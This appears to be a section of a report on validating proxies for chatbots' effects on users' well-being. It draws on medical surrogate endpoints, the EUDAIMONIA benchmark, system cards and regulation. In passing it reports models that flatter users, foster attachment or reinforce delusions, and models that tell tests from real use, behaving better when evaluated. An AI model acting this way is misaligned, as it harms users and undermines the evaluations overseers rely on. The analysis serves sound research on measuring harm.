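Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate, and they have learned to distrust plausible ones. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors treated the extra beats as a surrogate for that risk and gave patients drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, flecainide and encainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, more than double the death rate among patients on a placebo (26 of 743), according to Journal Watch.

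In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for any effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Write *S* for the surrogate, *Y* for the outcome and *W* for the treatment a person got. The main condition is

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Under this condition, once we know someone's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they got does not help us predict their outcome. The heart drugs violated it because they affected survival in some way that the count of extra heartbeats did not capture.

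Because the condition is hard to verify, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes whether patients with better surrogate values do better from whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In 12 trials of drugs given before breast-cancer surgery, patients with no tumour left after treatment had less than half the rate of relapse or death of other patients. Yet the treatments' effects on this surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for one type of breast cancer, effects on a different surrogate, survival without relapse, explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

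A developer choosing between models needs to know whether a difference between them on the proxy predicts a difference in what users later do. Evidence for this would be a dozen pairs of models, with both differences measured for each pair. Nobody seems to have published such data.

### A proxy that picks the wrong model

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to a plain model or a flattering one, with 100 in each group. The proxy is the share of conversations in which the user thanks the chatbot, and the outcome is well-being out of 10 after six months. Half of each group has many friends and half has few. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity everyone in the same half of a group is alike:

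| | Plain: thanks | Plain: well-being | Flattering: thanks | Flattering: well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many friends | 40% | 8.0 | 60% | 7.5 |
| Few friends | 20% | 5.0 | 40% | 4.5 |
| Average | 30% | 6.5 | 50% | 6.0 |

Across all 200 people, thanks and well-being correlate at 0.58, because people with many friends are happier and also thank the chatbot more. But a team that ranked the models by thanks would choose the flattering model, which lowers everyone's well-being by half a point.

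A team that had studied only users of the plain model would make a worse mistake. Among those users, a rate of thanks 20 percentage points higher is associated with well-being 3 points higher. The flattering model's rate of thanks is 20 percentage points higher, so the team would predict that it raises well-being by 3 points. More data from users of the plain model would make the team more confident in this mistaken prediction.

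### Combining several early signals

A single signal is easy to move without moving the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment records which version each person got and some early signals, but the later outcome is missing. A set of older records contains the same signals and the later outcome, but not the treatment. The method has three steps:

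1. Use the older records to estimate the expected outcome for people with given early signals and background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the comparison group's average index from that of the group with the new version.

In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each signal by a weight and adding the results. Suppose that in the older records each extra evening a week with friends predicts 0.3 points more well-being a year later, and each extra point of distress predicts 0.5 points less. If a new model reduces time with friends by 0.2 evenings a week but lowers distress by 0.1 points, the predicted effect on well-being is 0.3 × (−0.2) + (−0.5) × (−0.1) = −0.01 points, or almost nothing.

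This prediction is correct only under three assumptions. People must get the new version at random, or as good as at random once researchers adjust for background characteristics. The version must affect the later outcome only through the early signals, which is Prentice's condition again. And the signals must predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older records. A developer can guarantee random assignment but can't test the other two when the data are divided this way.

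Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate the danger. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more. Clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so a company that judged it by clicks alone would overestimate sales. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because clickbait raises clicks more than it raises interest.

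The method worked well in a test on a job-training programme in California, for which Athey and colleagues had nine years of data. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over the whole period, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. But here the early signal was the outcome itself, measured sooner. Experts from online platforms told Sigerson and colleagues that such a signal is often hard to improve on. They cite *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a Netflix study in which launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of tests. An exception comes from Facebook, where people who were sent only the most relevant notifications spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

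This is a reason to ask chatbot users about loneliness after a few weeks instead of a year, which would shorten the human study but not replace it. Asking within minutes would be too soon, because the relief people feel right after a conversation may not last.

Confounders such as free time can also distort the weights if researchers learn them from ordinary usage records. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

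Learning the weights from past experiments is safer, but it takes at least as many long experiments as there are signals, and few companies have enough. Companies also tend to stop an experiment early when a change is obviously bad, so they have the least long-term evidence about harmful changes.

Even a large collection of experiments can mislead. If chance puts slightly happier people in one group, both the early signal and the later outcome will look better there, and the two apparent effects will match even if the change being tested did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then estimating the effect on the signal in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other.

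### Tests of what models do

EUDAIMONIA, the test by Huang and colleagues, is the most thorough current attempt to score behaviour that might foster attachment or prolong use. Of its 969 prompts, 322 are opening messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and language models rewrote the other 647 from real messages. A judge model checks the replies for nine behaviours, including flattery, claims to have feelings, hooks that keep the conversation going, and failing to say "I am an AI" to someone who treats the chatbot as a person.

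Huang and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human annotators in 82.2% of comparisons, while two people agreed with each other in 86.7%. The gap was wider for flattery, at 70% compared with 90%. Judges from two other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order but differed in strictness. One judge flagged 79.3% of replies for conversation hooks, and another flagged 49.3%. So a developer can use the test to compare models under one judge, but a fixed limit such as "no more than 20% failures" means little unless everyone uses the same judge.

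These checks show that the test measures the intended behaviours fairly well, but not that the behaviours harm anyone. Huang and colleagues say that they measure precursors of harm rather than harm itself. They chose the behaviours after sessions with psychologists, talks with safety staff at AI companies, and work with lawyers in cases involving suicides. They also drew on research into what makes people like one another. These are good reasons to suspect that the behaviours lead to harm, but doctors also had good reasons to prescribe flecainide to heart attack patients before a trial found that it increased their risk of death.

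Trials support parts of the list. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier versions of a model made people more attached to it but had no detectable effect on their emotional health. A model that fails fewer EUDAIMONIA checks may therefore make users less attached without improving their emotional health. The trial's friendliness score is probably the best-supported proxy for attachment so far, because the researchers randomly assigned how friendly each person's chatbot was. But every version came from one model, so we don't know whether an unrelated model with the same score would have the same effect.

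Older tests measure some of the same things. DarkBench tests for manipulative design, HumaneBench for respect for users' well-being, and AnthroBench for human-like behaviour. None of them uses real messages from users to an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the AnthroBench study as an example of a test backed by a human experiment. That experiment concerned how people perceive the chatbot, but people can see a chatbot as human-like without depending on it.

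The Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation are a warning against assuming the remaining links, since more manipulative tactics did not reliably mean more influence.

### Simulated users and live classifiers

A simulated user can extend a test beyond the first reply. Huang and colleagues had a small model play the user for three more exchanges in 270 conversations. A behaviour appeared in later replies in 82.4% of cases when the model's first reply had shown it, and in 45.9% when it had not. First replies are therefore informative, but testing only them would underestimate how often users encounter these behaviours in longer conversations.

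That check compares one automated test with another. The comparisons with real people described earlier went badly. For now, simulated users are useful for eliciting a model's behaviour over many turns, but not for predicting how that behaviour affects people.

Classifiers run on live conversations have the advantage of using data from real users. The ones described earlier roughly agree with human raters or, in the ChatGPT study, with users' own survey answers. But this agreement doesn't show that people will be better off if a model update halves the number of flagged conversations. The update might only make users less likely to mention their regrets in the conversation.

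Acting on the flags can also make them a worse proxy. Buyse and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where doctors who see a poor early result switch the patient to a stronger treatment, which changes how long the patient lives. If a developer moves every flagged user to a more careful model, a flag may stop predicting harm because the developer is preventing it. This is good for users, but the developer can no longer compare two models by counting flags.

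### Why approval is a poor proxy

Thumbs-up ratings are plentiful and cost almost nothing, but they can be misleading about harm. Users gave above-average approval to the Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Given the option, most people chose a sycophantic chatbot, and the appeal of a friendly chatbot faded with use.

Collecting ratings from more users averages out noise, but it doesn't remove a bias towards flattery. Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether a reply helps the user to live with uncertainty or consider another person's view. In the case of the ambiguous romantic signals, a reply that says nobody knows what the silence means might score higher. Scoring would cost as little as collecting ratings, but as they acknowledge, researchers would first have to validate the scores against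 outcomes that matter.

### How a good proxy goes bad

A proxy can stop predicting the outcome once developers optimize for it. One expert consulted by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a team whose past experiments show that changes which bring people back after 7 days also bring them back after 60. The team could then send everyone a notification every seventh day. The 7-day return rate would rise, but for a reason unrelated to whether people still want the product two months later.

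EUDAIMONIA may face this problem soon. The lowest failure rate fell from 27.2% for a model released in April 2026 to 13.8% for one released in September, and the prompts had been public since May. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra did best on both the public prompts and 229 longer conversations that Huang and colleagues had kept private. This is good evidence that the developers had not just trained their models on the published prompts. But the private conversations test for the same nine behaviours. Training models to avoid those could leave, or even encourage, another behaviour that keeps people attached, such as bringing up personal details from months ago. Keeping the prompts private doesn't protect against that, and only a study of users would reveal it.

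A total score can also obscure changes between models. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks overall than Opus 4.7, but its failure rate on disclosing that it is an AI rose by 16.3 percentage points. If disclosure matters more for dependence than the other behaviours do, the total would wrongly suggest that Opus 5.5 is less likely to make users dependent.

Finally, a proxy can weaken as people and their circumstances change. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival across 10 trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues point to the new drugs that patients could take once the disease had worsened. A proxy for loneliness could weaken in the same way if, for example, people who now use only one chatbot begin to use several.

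### When to check a proxy and when to retire it

Developers should run the cheap test on every major update. Nobody has established how often they should repeat the human study behind it, but once a year seems a reasonable minimum given how far scores moved between April and September 2026. They should repeat it sooner if they have trained on the proxy, added a feature such as voice or memory, or built a model that scores outside the range earlier trials covered.

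The study should compare two versions that differ clearly on the proxy, and the team should write down the predicted effect beforehand. Suppose a proxy predicts that a new version will reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD. A trial with 1,570 people per group would estimate the effect to within about 0.07 SD either way. These are four possible results:

| Effect on loneliness (95% confidence interval) | What to do with the proxy |
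|---|---|
| −0.09 SD (−0.16 to −0.02) | Keep it |
| −0.05 SD (−0.12 to 0.02) | Collect more data before relying on it again |
| 0.00 SD (−0.07 to 0.07) | Stop using it for loneliness |
| +0.09 SD (0.02 to 0.16) | Retire it and review past decisions based on it |

If the result is zero, the interval excludes the predicted benefit, so the proxy has failed even though nobody was harmed. If the result is −0.05 SD, the interval includes both the prediction and no effect. A developer that treated such a result as confirmation would almost never retire a proxy.

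The study should also include two model versions that score the same on the proxy but differ in some other way, such as how much memory they have. If people do worse with one version, the proxy is missing a cause of harm. In that case, a good score is not enough to release a model without a human study, though a bad score may still be a good reason to hold one back.

One trial can show that a proxy is unreliable, but it isn't enough to show that the proxy is reliable. A developer that runs one trial a year would need over a decade to match the 12 breast-cancer trials. Athey and colleagues propose a shared library that records which early signals have matched long-term results, and in which kinds of study. AI developers could build one much faster together if each published the effects it measured on both the proxy and people, including when the two didn't match.

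## Making such evidence a regular part of releasing models

A shared library of effects on people can't grow until developers routinely measure these effects. The documents they publish with new models mostly cover the models' answers rather than their effects on people.

### What developers report now

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm are long conversations with a simulated user designed to draw out bad replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Astra scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI warns that it chose difficult cases, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use. Real users mainly supply test material. For example, OpenAI measured factual errors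 using conversations that users had flagged as wrong.

OpenAI introduced the emotional reliance test in October 2025, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. A language model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The "emotional reliance" scores in these cards therefore measure only replies, and a model could get a perfect score while many of its users came to depend on it.

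Later cards build on the same approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both list the simulated conversations alongside MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes as a test of AI responses developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has seven safety highlights at the front. According to the list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), they cover topics such as hacking, AI self-improvement and resistance to misuse, and none concerns users' well-being.

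Anthropic's cards are similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's results on user well-being were broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that these tests assess how the model handles requests. Such tests can still lead to changes in what users get. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm, and it largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its claude.ai app. Its published figures on sycophancy come from real conversations, but they too describe what the model wrote.

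Developers have measured how their models affect people, but not as a routine step before release. Google DeepMind recorded what participants believed and did in its experiments, but it tested deliberate manipulation rather than the slow effects of ordinary use. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the 2025 studies of ChatGPT users described earlier. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) calls these a first step and notes that longer studies may be needed to observe meaningful changes in well-being.

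Outside evaluators have also mostly tested models rather than studied what users later do. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Clinicians already understand how half of the 14 behaviours tested affect people in crisis, but because the users were simulated, the results can't show how many real users are better off.

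Tests with simulated users may be getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that is more careful when a conversation looks like a test could score well and still flatter real users. Developers could check for this by comparing scores on simulated and live conversations.

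### A programme in five steps

A developer could add human evidence without running a large trial for every update. In this proposal, cheap tests decide when the expensive studies are necessary:

| Step | Trigger | Who runs it | Duration | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests | Every new model or change to its standing instructions | Safety team | Days | Whether this version goes out |
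| Short human trial | A score outside the range of earlier trials, or a major new feature | Research team, with an outside ethics board | 3 to 4 weeks | Whether the new behaviour becomes the default |
| Staged rollout with a holdout | Every release | Product team, with separate analysts | 2 weeks, then up to a year for the holdout | Whether to pause or withdraw the version |
| Standing panel | None, since it runs all the time | Outside survey institute | A survey every 3 months | Which behaviours to investigate or reduce |
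| Deactivation or skill study | Once a year, or sooner after a warning from the panel | University team | 4 to 6 months | Long-standing defaults, and which proxies to trust |

Suppose earlier trials covered models that flatter users in 10% to 25% of test conversations. A developer can release a new model that does so in 15% after output tests alone. If the rate is 35%, the model needs a new trial or more training to reduce the flattery, because the earlier trials didn't test how people respond to that much.

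To keep the trial short, the developer needs a pool of volunteers who have already consented and answered a baseline survey. The trial would estimate an effect to within about 0.07 SD either way, given 450 people per group, several surveys and the correlations assumed in the discussion of sample size. The developer could commit to making the new behaviour the default only if the result rules out a harm of 0.1 SD or more. A harmless model would fail this rule about one time in five, and the developer would then have to extend the trial or reduce the flattery. A looser rule would delay fewer harmless models but let more harmful ones through. A model that passes could still do damage that takes longer than four weeks to appear.

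During the rollout, analysts watch for signals that appear quickly, such as complaints and signs of crisis in conversations, while a small random group of users keeps the old version. The person who can stop the rollout should not have a bonus that depends on the number of daily users. Some testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but no one stopped it.

The panel is meant to detect slower changes. It might consist of 12,000 users who agree to quarterly surveys and, separately, to let researchers link their answers to their usage records. The survey institute keeps surveying people who stop using the product. Paying $10 per survey would cost $480,000 a year. Each quarter the institute recruits new people to replace those who drop out of the panel and to include newer users. One question could ask how often people return to the chatbot with a worry it has already answered, which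 would pick up cases like Tomas's daily question about his front door.

A developer can also run an experiment within the panel by randomly giving half the members a less flattering setting. With 20% dropout in each half, comparing the two halves can reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 SD. But with three outcomes and four surveys a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46% if the tests are independent. A single bad result should therefore lead to an investigation rather than withdrawal of the model.

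For the yearly study, the developer could alternate between asking users to give up the AI for two weeks and testing what they can do without it. Students are a good group to start with because coursework accounts for about one in eight conversations on a major assistant, according to an estimate Fan cites. Tests should come weeks after the AI help ends. In a study of 120 people that Fan also cites, those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the comparison group on a surprise test 45 days later. If ordinary use had that effect, the developer could have the AI give students hints by default.

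A start-up with 50,000 users can't do all this. It could run the output tests and pay a small fee to join a panel that several companies share. The full programme makes sense for services with tens of millions of users, where even a rare harm affects many people.

### Models change faster than studies finish

The main objection is that the evidence will arrive too late. OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a new default model on 6 August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026). It published cards or appendices for further models on 3 September, 22 September, 7 October, 26 October and 17 November, an average of one every three weeks. Anthropic published cards for new models on 1 and 22 September, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more on 9 November. Some of these models serve different users or tasks, so they didn't all replace one another. But if a study of one version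 took as long as the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues, few people would still be using that version when the results came out.

Studying behaviours instead of model versions solves much of this problem. Every model flatters its users to some degree, and either gives a student the answer or holds it back. If a trial shows how different amounts of flattery affect people, a developer can measure how much next month's model flatters users and estimate the effect. The panel's experiment can also continue through every update.

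This answer fails when the product changes. On 29 September, OpenAI added a description of "dots" to the Astra card. Dots are agents that work continuously on a user's behalf. The trials so far have mostly studied people who open a chat, ask something and leave, so their results may not apply to someone whose agent answers messages while that person sleeps.

The cause of a change in a panel is also hard to identify. If the panel's members become lonelier between March and June and the company released three models in that time, the surveys alone won't show which model was responsible, or whether any was. The holdouts may help, but only if they are large enough.

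By the time a harm appears, the model suspected of causing it may be gone. Transluce could test GPT-4o and other older models only through APIs, because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps, where the models may have behaved differently. Companies could keep each widely used model for two years, along with its app instructions and safety filters, and let researchers run further tests of its behaviour, though these tests wouldn't recreate what users went through.

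Some evidence will come late however a study is designed. Suppose a behaviour seriously harms 0.1% of users a year and a study takes 18 months to show it. In a service with 100 million users, 150,000 people will have been harmed by then. The developer can reduce that number by acting on weaker evidence when the remedy is minor and easy to reverse. Making a chatbot less flattering after one worrying panel result would do little harm if the result was a false alarm, whereas removing a feature that people rely on for work would need stronger evidence.

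### Reasons not to look

A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep people coming back, including those who would be better off if they didn't. A study can estimate how much revenue the company would lose by putting these users' well-being first. If the less flattering setting makes the panel slightly less lonely but 3% of its members cancel, the company has to make a documented choice between well-being and revenue.

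Lawyers may see that record as a danger. In American lawsuits, the other side can usually demand internal research, and evidence that the company knew of a harm weakens its position. Reuters reported in November 2025 on court filings about a 2020 Meta project called Mercury. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the work without publishing it. Meta said the study's method was flawed. It may be right, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The natural response to that problem is to run a better study, but other companies may have concluded from the case that it is safer not to run one.

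Selective publication has long distorted medical evidence. In a 2008 paper, Turner and colleagues compared journal reports of antidepressant trials with the 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the published trials, 94% looked positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. If AI developers published in the same way, doctors, schools and parents would see mainly the reassuring results. When null results go unpublished, other teams also spend money testing the same harmless behaviour, and nobody can tell how well a proxy predicts harm.

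Four remedies address different parts of this:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public registration of studies | Hiding that a study took place, or changing its main outcome | Whether the company runs any |
| Independent analysts | A favourable reading of the data | Which questions the company lets them ask |
| Access to data for outsiders | Dependence on the company's own analysis | Outcomes that nobody recorded |
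| Shared funding | Control by whoever pays | Whether companies cooperate |

Registration is the cheapest option, but it works only if someone enforces it. US law requires many medical trials to report their results within a year of finishing. In 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that only 41% of the trials they checked had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. For AI, registration could backfire, because a company that must disclose every study of dependence but has no duty to run one can avoid bad news by running none. A registration rule therefore also needs to require companies to measure certain outcomes.

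A contract can help independent analysts. Transluce has published a template of its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has disclosed in detail the conditions that might affect its independence, so readers can judge these for themselves. A similar contract could cover studies of users. It should also guarantee access to the raw data and to any features the researchers need built, which the academics in the Facebook election studies did not have.

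Shared funding would deal with more of the problem. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies air pollution with roughly equal contributions from the US government and the motor industry, and neither controls the results. A similar body for AI could run the panel, with developers contributing in proportion to their number of users. This would also keep the first company to publish from looking worse than rivals that publish nothing. The body would still depend on developers to assign users to different settings, so they would have to do that as well as contribute money.

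Some legal protection might encourage companies to look for these harms. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a safety programme run by NASA can often avoid a penalty. Lawmakers could similarly reduce fines for a developer that reports a harm quickly and corrects it. They should be careful about shielding the findings from lawsuits, because injured users may have no other evidence.

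### Lessons from drug safety

Medicine already has a system for harms that appear after release. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the US in 1999. In a trial called APPROVe, its maker, Merck, gave Vioxx or a placebo to about 2,600 people to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months, so a month-long trial would almost certainly have missed it. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, by which time about 80 million people had taken it.

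American drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. The FDA also searches insurance claims and medical records for unusual patterns, and since 2007 it has been able to order further studies of a drug already on sale. Much of this could work for chatbots. Developers could report suicides and psychotic episodes linked to their products, and a regulator could order a trial when reports accumulate.

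Individual reports would work less well for the harms that are hardest to see. A patient with a rash may suspect the new pills, but someone whose chatbot has convinced him that his wife is lying has no reason to report a side effect. Medical records won't help much either, since doctors rarely note which chatbot a patient uses or for how long, and insurance codes don't record lost friendships. The panel would have to provide the data on use and outcomes that medical records provide for drugs.

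A drug also stays chemically the same for years, so reports about it all concern the same product, whereas reports about a chatbot may concern six different models within a year. This is another reason to record behaviours as well as version names. The FDA has leverage because no company can sell a new drug without its approval. Chatbots generally need no such approval, so a regulator that orders a study of one needs the power to fine the company or restrict the product if the company refuses.

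### What the law requires

Four sets of rules and inquiries bear on these harms, and none of them clearly requires a developer to compare users with a group that did not use the AI or used another version:

| Law or inquiry | Whom it covers | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Assessing and reducing large-scale risks, and reporting serious incidents |
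| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines designated as very large | Yearly risk assessments, and data for approved researchers |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs | Safety measures and a yearly report |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Seven companies | Answers to the agency's questions |

The AI Act, passed in 2024, bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A regulator enforcing this ban would need evidence about what people did, but the Act doesn't oblige developers to collect it in advance. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the rules for general-purpose models. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and the code lists studies with human participants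 as a possible method. It also calls for monitoring models after release, for example by collecting user feedback. A developer could probably satisfy all this without measuring loneliness or lost skills. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs and behaviour, which may not cover a chatbot that flatters each user slightly too much.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring outcome evidence. Companies must assess actual or foreseeable serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on such risks. Actual effects on well-being are hard to assess without studying people, but the Act prescribes no method, and companies can try to argue from usage data alone. These duties begin only after the European Commission designates a service, which it can do once the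 service has 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. Even if the Commission designates that function, the duties might not cover everything else people discuss with the chatbot.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in crisis and when a model suggests a helpline more readily. It also leaves out what happened to users afterward.

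In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of their companion chatbots, especially on children and teenagers. The agency can compel them to answer, so it may learn of unpublished studies, but a company that has never studied its users can truthfully reply that it has no results.

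Researchers have a similar problem under the Digital Services Act. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from designated services to study risks in the EU. If a designated chatbot company had kept a holdout for a year, researchers could request its records and compare the groups. But they can't make the company create a holdout or survey its users about their lives if it hasn't already done so.
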